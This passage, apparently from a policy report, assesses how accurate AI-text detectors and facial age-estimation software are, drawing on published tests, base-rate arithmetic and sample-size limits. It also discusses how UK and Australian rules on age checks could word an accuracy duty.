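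More recent evidence from real applicants does not show the bias reported in 2023. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Each applicant submitted five essays, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per essay would have put between 1% and 5% of those honest applicants under suspicion. The study did not find a higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English-language test. It covers only one selective programme, and GPTZero gave the researchers free access, so it is still necessary to ask whether a detector raises more false alarms for some groups. But the 2023 result is not enough to assume that a current commercial detector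 has the same bias.

Jabarian and Imas made the most useful comparison of 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four AI models produce matching texts. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed, depending on the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
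| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector missed very little AI text because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai did far better when Jabarian and Imas tuned its threshold separately for each genre, missing at most 4.4% of the texts from the AI model that had been hardest for it to detect. But they tuned it on the same passages they then scored, so this is a best case that a customer with unlabelled essays cannot reproduce.

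Jabarian and Imas proposed that whoever sets the policy should first cap the false-alarm rate, say at 0.5%, then adjust each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. The regulator or school then decides how many honest writers to risk accusing, and detectors can be compared even though each vendor's scores mean something different. Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap without losing much ability to catch AI text. The method needs a large sample of human writing similar to the writing under review. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their 1,992 passages are too few to test it reliably, because a single false alarm among them is a rate of 0.05%.

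Sample size also limits what a perfect score proves. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reported that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts in its sample. When a detector makes no errors on *n* texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 texts.

Larger tests have since lowered the limit. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 97% of fully AI-written ones. By the same rule, its false-alarm rate on texts like these is probably below about 0.03%. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, so the test was not independent. But Nakajima and Mizuno, who work at a Japanese university and a research institute, got a similar result with an earlier version, which flagged 1 of 5,000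 human-written abstracts.

Desai and colleagues also used a simple prompt to have general-purpose AI models detect AI-written text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught as large a share of the AI text as Pangram did and wrongly flagged one human text. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. A regulator can therefore check a detector's results cheaply with another company's model, though both tools could make the same mistake.

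The best AI detectors nearly always catch several hundred words of English that a current model wrote from a plain prompt and nobody altered, and they very rarely flag ordinary human prose. The common belief that detectors don't work is therefore out of date, but not every product is this accurate. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found the same tendency to label text AI-generated. Originality.ai had almost no false alarms in the 2025 comparison, though, so a brand's good result may not carry over to another version, setting or kind of text.

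### Where detectors still miss AI text

When a vendor keeps its detector's false alarms close to zero, the detector usually misses more AI-written text, and the misses are concentrated in particular kinds of text. Epoch AI showed three AI models five passages by a known writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors it tested missed 10% to 18% of these imitations. Pangram missed a quarter of the scientific ones, and nearly half of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

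Detectors can miss more AI text when it is a rewrite of human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models condense human abstracts into key points and expand them again. Pangram 3.3.2 labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Epoch AI had tested the same version of Pangram on plainly prompted text and found no misses. Both studies' results are probably right for the kind of text each used.

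A detector can suddenly stop working when a new AI model is released. In Nakajima and Mizuno's own experiments, detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually coped with its next one, but sometimes failed almost completely. For Meta's models, the catch rate fell from over 99% to 3.8% between one release and the next. Training on the new model fixed this. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, since each detector added its own false alarms. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after the tests, so these figures may not hold for its replacement, which could do better or worse.

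Short passages give a detector less text to analyze. Jabarian and Imas found false-alarm rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero on passages under 50 words, depending on genre. GPTZero missed 44% of short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 22%, though judging by these percentages, there were probably only about nine such passages. They also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram's accuracy dropped little.

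### Text that a person wrote and AI edited

The correct label for edited text is often unclear. If a student writes an essay and a chatbot fixes the grammar, Desai and colleagues' benchmarks count the result as AI prose, even at the lightest level of editing, which changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the edits exceed a threshold. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score Pangram on edited text, so its near-perfect record in their study excludes the cases most likely to be disputed.

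*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested older versions of Pangram and GPTZero on human writing with extremely minor AI edits. Pangram flagged 42.6% of the texts and GPTZero flagged 64.7%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged more than GPTZero did. It flagged 64% to 80% of lightly edited abstracts, depending on when they were published, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

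Results differed again for peer reviews that people wrote and AI polished. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reported that Pangram classified 74.7% of them as human, against 10.5% for GPTZero. If a conference bans AI entirely, Pangram would let most of these reviews through. If it allows polishing, GPTZero would cast suspicion on many reviewers who followed the rules. The tests used different versions, prompts and labels, so they don't show which detector is stricter. But a writer who uses AI only for permitted corrections cannot predict how a detector will classify the text, so a rule that allows such corrections shouldn't treat a flag as proof of a breach.

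### From error rates to wrongly flagged essays

Suppose a university checks essays with a detector that catches 98% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written text. How far it can trust a flag also depends on what share of the essays were written by AI. If very few were, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, just as most people who fail a spy-screening polygraph are innocent because so few of those tested are spies.

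| | 2% of essays AI-written | 10% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 196 | 980 |
| Human-written essays | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 90 |
| All flags | 294 | 1,070 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 8% |

In the first case, the university would wrongly accuse 98 students, a third of everyone it flagged, even though the detector classifies 99% of the essays correctly.

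Catching more AI-written essays would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Even if the detector caught every one, 98 of 298 flags would still be wrong. Reducing false alarms to the 1 in 5,000 that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram would leave about two wrong flags out of 198. The share of essays written by AI may also be far above 2%. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although the programme forbade it.

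These calculations cover only essays written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, screened one track with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 5,000, the chance that any of the rejected papers was written entirely by humans is small. But that rate doesn't measure how many of the papers were by people who had used AI only to edit their own writing.

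### What a vendor should publish first

*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) recommends that vendors publish independently audited rates for both kinds of error before anyone uses their detectors for consequential decisions. The FTC's order already lists much of the supporting material that a careful vendor would keep. Before a rule relies on a detector, its vendor should have to publish at least:

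- the numbers of false alarms and misses, with the numbers of texts tested, at the threshold customers will use and for each main type and length of text
- the sources of the test texts, why they resemble the texts the rule covers, and how the tester kept them out of the training data
- separate false-alarm rates for non-native English writers and any other group the rule is likely to affect
- results for lightly edited human text, with a definition of what the vendor counts as AI-written
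- the number of texts the detector refused to score, and how the tester counted refusals and "mixed" verdicts
- the detector's version, the AI models that wrote the test texts, and the date of the test
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and any ties they have to the vendor

The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. A vendor that advertises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 needs to test about 3,000 human-written texts without a single flag, and more if any are flagged. The vendor should also repeat the test whenever it changes the detector or a widely used new AI model comes out. Jabarian and Imas compare such routine public audits to the stress tests that regulators impose on banks. A school can apply this idea through a contract that names the tested version and requires fresh results before the vendor replaces it.

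## Testing facial age estimation independently

Facial age estimation, unlike AI-text detection, is already subject to routine public audits. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested vendors' software continuously since 2023, and a 2025 trial for the Australian government tested such products on schoolchildren. The best software looks excellent in NIST's results but very poor in the Australian tables at the ages that matter most. Much of this gap comes from the tests' different definitions of a mistake.

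### From a face to a number

The software learns from photographs labelled with each person's age, much as an AI-text detector learns from labelled text. Given a new selfie, it estimates an age, such as 16.4, which the platform or its supplier compares with a threshold. Age estimation needs only one photograph, which the supplier can delete afterwards, whereas face recognition compares two to establish identity.

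Facial age estimates are noisy. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues at NIST ran six programs on 1,991 of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken daily since 2000. The estimates changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day to the next, depending on the program. The team also ran the programs on a one-minute video of a colleague. The estimates varied even while the colleague kept still, and varied more with a smile or a frown. This variation can help a teenager who retries a failed scan.

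Some of the error depends on the person's face. All six programs overestimated Kalina's age, typically by around five years, and retaking the picture didn't fix that. In conference slides, Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reported that the average error of a program from the French company Idemia fell from 3.02 years to 1.99 when it also received an earlier photo of the same person with the age attached.

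The usual summary of accuracy is the mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

Mean absolute error does not show whether estimates are too high or too low, which is what matters most at a legal limit. Suppose one program estimates everybody's age as two years too low and another as two years too high. Both have a mean absolute error of 2 years. At a limit of 16, the first passes no children, and the second passes every 14- and 15-year-old.

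Even if a program doesn't tend to overestimate or underestimate age, and its average error is small, it can make many mistakes near the age limit. One example is a program whose errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of 1.5 years, about what the Australian trial reported for its best systems. With a limit of 16 and no buffer, it would pass about 30% of children on their 15th birthday and 40% of those aged 15 and a half. If the mean absolute error were 3 years, the figures would be 40% and 45%. For this reason, Hanaoka and colleagues call mean absolute error inappropriate for judging age checks, although they still use it as their main measure of how well software estimates age.

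### How NIST runs its evaluation

NIST's test is free and open to developers anywhere in the world. A developer can submit encrypted software at most once every four months, and NIST runs it on its own machines. Developers never get the test photographs, so they can't train on them, and the limit on entries makes it harder to tune a product by trial and error. NIST treats each program as a black box.

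The around eleven million photographs come from US government files. They include visa photos taken at consulates in Mexico, police mugshots, portraits from immigration offices, and webcam pictures of travellers at the border. Each has a recorded age. The first report, in May 2024, covered six programs, and NIST said that none clearly outperformed the others. By August 2025 there were 33 programs.

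NIST reports results separately for each version of a program. Its report card for innovatrics_003, from the Slovak company Innovatrics, is dated six days after the company submitted the program (NIST, 2026). The card gives the average error, the rates of both kinds of mistake and the share of photos the program couldn't process. It also breaks results down by age, sex and six regions of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity.

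The breakdown by group often matters more than the average. In the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, an earlier Innovatrics program misclassified 4.8% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older. The rate was 17% for young women born in East Africa and zero for young men born in Eastern Europe. A program from the German company Dermalog made the same mistake with 31% of young women from Eastern Europe and 11% of those from East Africa. A buyer therefore can't assume that every product is least accurate for the same groups.

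NIST is clear about the limits of its evaluation, which is not a certification and sets no pass mark. The entries are prototypes, which may differ from what a vendor sells. The tests use stored photos rather than live subjects, and they leave out disguises, make-up and other ways to fool the software. People photographed in a visa office also have good reason to pose properly. Picture quality makes a large difference. According to Biometric Update, the best program's miss rate in the first report was 4.7% on immigration-office portraits, but no program did better than 13.0% on border webcam pictures. A phone selfie taken in a bedroom may be closer in quality to the webcam pictures.

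### The Challenge 25 record

Under a Challenge 25 policy, a shop with an age limit of 18 serves anyone who looks at least 25 and asks everyone else for proof of age. NIST's version measures how often software estimates that a 17-year-old is 25 or older. It averages the rate over twelve groups (two sexes and six regions of birth) so that larger groups don't count for more. The table gives the best result on office portraits at four dates.

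| Date | Best miss rate | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 4.7% ± 1.7 | Incode |
| Autumn 2024 | 2.4% ± 1.1 | Idemia |
| August 2025 | 1.9% | Idemia |
| May 2026 | 1.7% ± 1.0 | Dermalog |

The autumn 2024 figure comes from Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*, and the latest from its *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The best miss rate fell by nearly two-thirds in two years, which is real progress, but most of the fall came in the first few months, and the later drops are smaller than the margins of error. The leader among dozens of entries has probably also had some luck.

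The record result is weak evidence of how accurate other programs are. Half of the 33 programs in the August 2025 report missed 7.8% or more of the 17-year-olds, and the worst missed 52.2%. Some of those were old versions that their developers had since replaced, which is a reason to ask for the version number. Dermalog held the record in May 2026, but its best program in the August 2025 report missed 13.4%.

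An estimate counts as a miss in this test only if it is more than seven years too high. With the threshold at 18 instead of 25, the same software would pass many more 17-year-olds, so the 1.7% miss rate is not the share it would wrongly admit to a service for adults.

The seven-year buffer means that some adults must find other proof of age. NIST calculated the share of adults each program would send to do so, counting every age from 18 to 71 equally. For Idemia's newer program, the share was 14.0%. Perfect software would still send 13%, because ages 18 to 24 make up 7 of those 54 years. Better software can make a narrower buffer safe, but as long as the buffer stays at seven years, adults under 25 will still need other proof.

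The algorithm that performs best on Challenge 25 may not be the right choice for a social media platform. In 2025, the British company Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the fewest Challenge 25 misses, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Singal (2026) found in September that the rankings still depend on the ages a buyer cares about, the demographic mix, the image resolution and the threshold (*NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

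Writers also still cite old figures. That same month, *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) used a NIST mean error of 3.08 years as an example. That figure matches the best result on the Mexican visa photos in the first report, published more than two years earlier.

### What the Australian trial found at 16

The Australian trial tested conditions much closer to those the law was about to create. The Age Check Certification Scheme ran the trial and recruited 13 vendors of age estimation, most of which had products in use or close to it. Besides the school visits and mystery shopping, its staff ran technical tests, interviewed vendors and read their documents. Most of the face tests were done on school students, so the results are densest for ages 13 to 19.

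For the limit of 16, the trial pooled the results of six providers:

| True age | Tests | Passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 94% |
| 20 | 1,174 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 99% |

Without a buffer, the software passed nearly three-quarters of the 15-year-olds and well over half of the 14-year-olds. With an age limit of 13, seven providers' products similarly passed 63% of 12-year-olds and 45% of 10-year-olds.

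The trial left two more providers out of the table for 16 because their "consistent poor performance" would have skewed it unfairly. Excluding them may be fair to the other six, but a regulator wants to know how poorly a product on the market can perform. Two of the remaining six also did poorly with people over 16.

Random error alone can't explain the pattern, because estimates scattered evenly around the children's true ages would have put fewer than half of the 15-year-olds at 16 or more. The products must have overestimated these children's ages on average, unless the vendors had set the real threshold below 16. The average error for 15-year-olds was 3.02 years, about double the 1.3 to 1.5 years that the report's summary gives for the best systems.

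The report's text and table also give different figures for false alarms. The software wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds according to the text, but 13.9% and 8.7% according to the table. In the text, acceptance consistently exceeds 95% only from the age of 19, but in the table it is 97.6% at 18 and drops to 93.7% at 19. The table's figures are safer to cite because the table includes sample sizes and its pass and rejection rates add up to 100%.

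The share of wrong passes also depends on which children try. Pooling every test of a child under 16 gives a miss rate of 43%, because the trial ran far more tests on younger children than on 15-year-olds. NIST's suggested remedy is to weight each age's miss rate by how many people are that age and how likely they are to try to get past the check:

overall miss rate = Σ (*w* × *p* × miss rate) / Σ (*w* × *p*)

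Here *w* is an age's share of the population, *p* is the chance that someone of that age tries, and the sums run over every age below the limit. For a limit of 18, Hanaoka and colleagues assume for illustration that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. They say the numbers are rough and expect a local analyst to replace them. For Australia, this weighting would raise the overall rate well above 43%, since children just under the limit probably have the most reason to try.

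### The dispute over the headline

*Part A*, the main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, lists as its first key finding that age checks "can be done in Australia" and can be "private, robust and effective". Part D, the volume on estimation, likewise concludes that age estimation can work effectively there. However, 73% of 15-year-olds passed, which is not apparent from the headline finding.

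The headline is easier to defend as a statement about age checks in general, since the trial also covered identity documents and parental consent. Part A also acknowledges that no single method suits every use or is guaranteed to work everywhere. But a minister deciding whether face scans can enforce an age limit of 16 needed the table more than the headline.

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over the preliminary report and press release. The group said that the claim that the technology is private and effective was aspirational, that the software makes many errors for people between the ages of 15 and 18, and that the whole report reads like marketing for the industry.

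The group is right about errors, as the trial's own tables show. Its complaint about marketing also has some merit. Part D reproduces Yoti's published figures for its own product as evidence that the technology is improving, with average error falling from 3.22 years in 2019 to 2.4 in 2025. The group also objected that the trial judged privacy from vendors' policies. Part D does compare each vendor's privacy policy with the vendor's own account of its practice, but the two could match and both be false. The group also calls the under-16 rule a trojan horse for government digital identity, which is a claim about motives that an accuracy test cannot settle.

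According to the trial, nobody should use estimation to enforce an exact age without accepting a margin of error or adding a buffer. Part D calls it "a fundamental misunderstanding" to test the software that way. With a buffer, a platform with a limit of 16 might pass people whose estimate is 19 or higher, block those who are clearly too young, and send everyone in between to another check. If a scan put a 14-year-old at 16, as in eSafety's example of Jackie, the platform would then ask for more evidence.

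This is a good answer about how to use the product, but it leaves open whether a three-year buffer is enough. The table uses a threshold of 16, so it doesn't show how many 15-year-olds would be estimated at 19 or older. We can make a rough estimate using a bell curve with the table's spread of 2.92 years and its 73% pass rate, which also reproduces the reported average error for 15-year-olds almost exactly. On that curve, the typical estimate for a 15-year-old is nearly 18, and about a third of 15-year-olds would still pass at 19. The same method gives about a fifth of 14-year-olds. These results are hard to reconcile with the trial's statement that misses at this limit "tend to zero" once the estimate reaches 19 or 20.

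The estimate pools six products, and the best of them would do better. A good product with a wide enough buffer can keep misses low. In NIST's August 2025 results, the leading program estimated that only 0.5% of 15-year-olds were 25 or over. The regulator needs to see each product's miss rate at the buffer the platform will use.

The buffer defence also depends on platforms knowing how to set a buffer. Part D found that few vendors gave clear guidance on how wide a buffer should be or when to ask for a document. Some businesses using the software were unsure how to adjust it, and some systems returned only a yes or no, with no explanation of the uncertainty.

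### How many tests are enough

Vendors like to report a test with no errors at all. As with the AI-text detectors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* clean tests. To see why, suppose the true miss rate is *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

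(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A vendor that wants to show a miss rate under 1% therefore needs 300 tests with no misses. One miss raises the requirement to about 470 tests, and two raise it to about 630.

The requirement applies separately to every group that matters. Showing an error rate under 1% for 15-year-olds in each of NIST's twelve combinations of sex and region would take at least 3,600 tests without an error. The Australian trial had 374 tests of 15-year-olds in total.

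An error-free result for a small group can look more certain than it is. NIST's table gives Idemia's newer program a miss rate of "0.000 ± 0.000" for 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. The standard formula for a margin of error gives zero when a test finds no errors, which would explain the entry. If the group contained 300 photographs, the true rate could still be 1%.

When a test does find errors, the standard formula works well enough. For a measured rate *r* in *n* tests, the 95% interval is roughly

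*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

For the 15-year-olds in the trial, *r* is 0.733 and *n* is 374, so the margin is 4.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 69% to 78%. The trial's table lists a "margin of error" of 0.3 in the same column, but that number fits the average error in years, not the pass rate.

Even the interval of 69% to 78% is too narrow, because the formula assumes 374 independent tests. The tests came from six providers, about 62 for each. A child who tried several products counts several times, and those results are related. Most of the products will probably overestimate the age of a 15-year-old who looks older, just as all six of NIST's programs overestimated Kalina's age. In the extreme case, if the same 62 children had taken every test and each child had got the same answer every time, the trial would contain only 62 independent results, and the interval would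 widen to between 62% and 84%.

Even with the wider interval, the software is too inaccurate to enforce a limit of 16, since most 15-year-olds pass at either end of it. Repeated tests do more to weaken claims of near-perfect accuracy. A vendor could scan 30 teenagers ten times each and report 300 tests without a miss. If each face gives much the same result every time, the evidence is closer to that from 30 tests, and the true miss rate could be as high as 10%.

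### A checklist for a sound test

NIST's evaluation and the Australian trial make up for some of each other's weaknesses. NIST has huge numbers, hidden images and named versions, but only archived photographs. The trial had real teenagers in front of real cameras, but too few 15-year-olds and a report that contradicts itself. A regulator or buyer who commissions a new test, or reads someone else's, can check that:

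- The tester keeps the images, and the vendor has never seen them or trained on them.
- The people and cameras resemble those the rule will affect. For a limit of 16, that means plenty of 14- to 17-year-olds using ordinary phones.
- The report gives misses and false alarms separately for each year of age near the limit, at the threshold and buffer that the platform will use.
- Each sex and each main ethnic group has enough people in it to support an error rate of its own.
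- The report counts people as well as tests, and its margins of error allow for anyone tested more than once.
- Somebody tries to fool the tool, including by simply trying again, and publishes how often it worked without publishing instructions. NIST leaves this out, and the trial's Part A warns that the products "cannot be considered infallible".
- The report names the exact version and the date.
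- The tester publishes the failures by name. If there is a good reason to leave a product out of the averages, the report shows the results both with and without it.

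## Writing an accuracy duty for age checks

A test can measure how often a face scan passes a 15-year-old, but somebody still has to decide what error rate is acceptable and define it in terms a court can apply. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this. Neither the British nor the Australian rules on age checks set a maximum error rate, so regulators and courts have to decide afterwards what counts as accurate enough.

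### Five ways to word the duty

The wordings in the table are simplified examples for an age limit of 16.

| Form of duty | Example | Easy to enforce against | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Pass no more than 5% of 15-year-olds | A tool that exceeds the limit in a test | Test on a flattering group, or buy a good tool and rarely use it |
| List of qualities | Use a check that is accurate, robust, reliable and fair | A platform with no evidence on one of the qualities | Produce paperwork on every quality |
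| Reasonable steps | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s out | A platform that does nothing or ignores obvious warnings | Take many visible steps and argue that better ones cost too much |
| Buffer and second check | Accept a face scan only if the estimate is 19 or more, otherwise check a document | A platform with the wrong settings | Use software that overestimates ages, or allow endless retries |
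| Certification | Use a product certified to ISO/IEC 27566 | A platform whose product has no certificate | Certify one version and run another |

A number is the clearest of these, but only if the drafter also specifies what it applies to. If the rule limits misses alone, a tool that blocks everybody complies, so the rule needs a limit on false alarms too. It also has to name the ages at which the limits apply. If Australia had capped the miss rate for all under-16s at 50%, the six products in the government's trial would have met the cap, with a pooled rate of 43%, while passing 73% of the 15-year-olds. Numbers also go out of date. The best miss rate in NIST's tests fell by nearly two-thirds in two years, so a limit that was demanding in 2024 could be lax by 2026. The figure therefore probably belongs in a regulator's guidance, which is quicker to revise than a statute.

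Requiring a buffer and a second check has a practical advantage, because an inspector can simply read the settings. But the second check does less than it seems to. Let *m*₁ be the share of under-age users who pass the face scan despite the buffer, and *m*₂ the share of the remainder who then pass the second check:

overall miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

If the scan passes 20% of 14-year-olds and the document check passes 2% of those the scan stops, the overall rate is 21.6%. A perfect document check would only lower that to 20%, because the children who fooled the scan never reach it. The document check mainly helps older users whom the scan wrongly stopped. To let fewer children through, the platform needs a wider buffer or better software.

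A fixed buffer also treats all software alike, and three years is a thin margin if a product overestimates teenagers' ages by two. It would be better to require each product to use a buffer large enough to keep its measured misses under a limit, which would make the rule a numerical duty again.

Certification leaves the required level of accuracy to whoever writes the standard. The first part of ISO/IEC 27566, the international standard for age checks, is a framework that sets out the characteristics an age-check system should have and how to describe them, but it does not fix a maximum error rate. A regulator can therefore use a certificate as assurance that someone examined the product and documented its performance, but still has to decide whether that performance is acceptable. Whether a certificate should also protect a platform in court depends largely on how independent the certifier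 is.

### Ofcom's "highly effective" test

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that carry pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. The requirement covers both the kind of check and the way the service uses it, so buying a good tool and setting it badly is not enough. Ofcom judges a method by four criteria:

- Technical accuracy is how well the method determines age under test conditions.
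- Robustness is how well it works in unexpected or real conditions, including when children try simple tricks.
- Reliability is whether the result is reproducible and rests on trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness is how far the method avoids biased results for particular groups.

Ofcom set no numerical threshold for any of them. When it published its guidance in January 2025, it thought the evidence did not yet support one, but it left open adding one later. For methods that estimate age, it suggests a buffer like the one in Challenge 25.

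Separating accuracy from robustness is useful because a vendor can't rely on laboratory results to show that its tool works on selfies taken in a bedroom. The reliability criterion also catches scans that give different answers from one attempt to the next, a problem that an average error hides. But the criteria include no numbers, so they don't define how poor a result must be to fail. Ofcom can easily act against a pornography site that only asks visitors to tick a box saying they are 18, since it has ruled out self-declaration. It would find it much harder to prove that a scan which passes one in ten 17-year-olds falls short of "highly effective".

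A dispute over Pornhub may show how much the criteria can settle without a numerical threshold. Burt (2026) reported in September, in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*, that Ofcom was investigating the checks used by Aylo, the site's owner. Device-level checks rely on the phone or computer, rather than each website, to establish the user's age. They are not among the seven methods Ofcom lists as capable of being highly effective, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

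Device-level checks could do well on reliability, because the device gives the same answer every time. Their accuracy depends on how the device maker learned the user's age, which a website may be unable to check. Robustness looks like the weak point, since a child who borrows a parent's unlocked phone might pass as the parent. Laboratory error rates don't show how common that is, so Ofcom would need to know how families share devices.

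The answer matters to social media too. Stanciuc reports that Meta argued in August 2026 for "a single reliable age signal" from the operating system or app store. Apple already offers app developers the age range associated with a device, and eSafety encourages platforms to use it as one signal among several. The regulator found that some platforms, which it didn't name, had declined to do so or were still considering it, including some that had spent years calling for app stores to do more.

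### Australia's "reasonable steps"

Australia's duty is broader and vaguer than Britain's. A civil penalty requires evidence that the platform "has not implemented appropriate systems and processes", according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. A court would consider which steps the platform could have taken, how well they work, what they cost, what else they affect, and which of them the platform took. A tool's error rate matters mainly as evidence that a better step was available.

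This leaves platforms to learn the standard partly from the regulator's complaints. The law firm Clayton Utz told clients in May 2026 that amended rules and eSafety's first compliance update gave them considerably more guidance than they had when the duty began (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi (2026), in *Social media minimum age restrictions*). This helps cautious platforms, but because the guidance came after the duty began, less cautious ones can argue that nobody had told them what to do.

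Platforms can defend some bad steps by citing a legitimate concern. eSafety's guidance tells platforms to avoid wrongly blocking people aged 16 or over. At least one platform gave this as its reason for inviting users who had declared an age under 16 to take an age check. eSafety thought it obvious that many children would try the check.

Platforms initially reported removing or restricting 4.7 million accounts. By the start of March 2026, they had reported over 310,000 more, a figure that includes attempts to open new accounts. In eSafety's early 2026 survey, the share of parents whose child had an account on at least one platform fell from 49.7% to 31.3%.

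Most children who already had accounts on the biggest platforms nonetheless kept them. The survey asked parents whose child had used each service before the rule:

| Platform | Child still had an account |
|---|---|
| Snapchat | 69.4% |
| TikTok | 69.3% |
| Instagram | 69.1% |
| Facebook | 63.6% |
| YouTube | 48.5% |

The software's mistakes explain only part of this, since two-thirds of the parents whose child kept an account said the platform had not yet asked for an age check. Most platforms did not use outside age checks at or near sign-up. Some platforms blocked children who entered an under-16 birth date but lifted the block within hours, so a child could return the next day and claim to be older. Models that infer age from account activity sometimes took months to flag anyone.

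Reports from parents often failed as well. eSafety's example is Jessie, a 14-year-old whose mother gave the platform her child's username, name and date of birth. The platform asked for a legal letter proving that she was the parent. She didn't want to pay a lawyer, and Jessie kept the account. On other platforms, moderators looked through a reported account and left it open, without requesting an age check, if they found no sign of the child's age.

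### The tool's accuracy and the platform's use of it

A simple formula separates these two kinds of failure. Let *c* be the share of under-age account holders whom a platform checks, and *m* the share of those checked who pass. If nobody leaves voluntarily:

share who keep an account = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*

If a platform checks a third of its under-16s with a perfect tool, two-thirds keep their accounts. If it checks all of them with a scan that passes 59%, the trial's rate for 14-year-olds, 59% keep them. Checking everyone with a poor tool can therefore remove more under-16s' accounts than checking a third with a perfect one. Improving the scan helps much only once the platform checks a large share of its under-16s.

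The best argument for the Australian wording is that "reasonable steps" covers both *c* and *m*, while a limit on the tool's error rate constrains only *m*. The argument for adding a number is that the Australian rule doesn't specify either, so a platform can fall short on both and still dispute that it has broken the law. A regulator could keep the broad duty and make each platform report *c* and *m* every few months and explain any figure worse than a published benchmark. The regulator would have to estimate the number of under-age users independently, perhaps from surveys, because a platform can't count under-age users it hasn't detected.

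### What retries do to an error rate

The value of *m* depends on how many attempts a child gets, and some platforms allowed ten or more. Even the recommended maximum of five is generous if the software is poor. If one scan passes a 14-year-old 59% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one pass in five is

1 − (1 − 0.59)⁵ = 1 − 0.41⁵ ≈ 0.99

That 99% is an upper bound for children who only rescan their own face. A 14-year-old who looks 18 will probably pass the first time, and one who looks 12 may fail every time. If each child always got the same answer, the share passing would stay at 59% however many attempts the platform allowed.

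The true figure lies somewhere between 59% and 99%. Suppose half of 14-year-olds pass 98% of the time and the other half pass 20% of the time. The average for a single scan is still 59%. After five scans, nearly everyone in the first group has passed, along with 67% of the second group (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 84% overall. Any such mixture comes out below 99%, since many of the extra attempts go to children who would have passed anyway. This calculation leaves out children who learn from each failure or have an older brother take the scan, and they may do better.

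Retries can also cancel out a buffer. On a rough estimate from the trial's figures, about a fifth of 14-year-olds would pass a single scan with the threshold at 19. Five attempts could raise that to as much as 67%, which is more than would pass in one attempt with no buffer.

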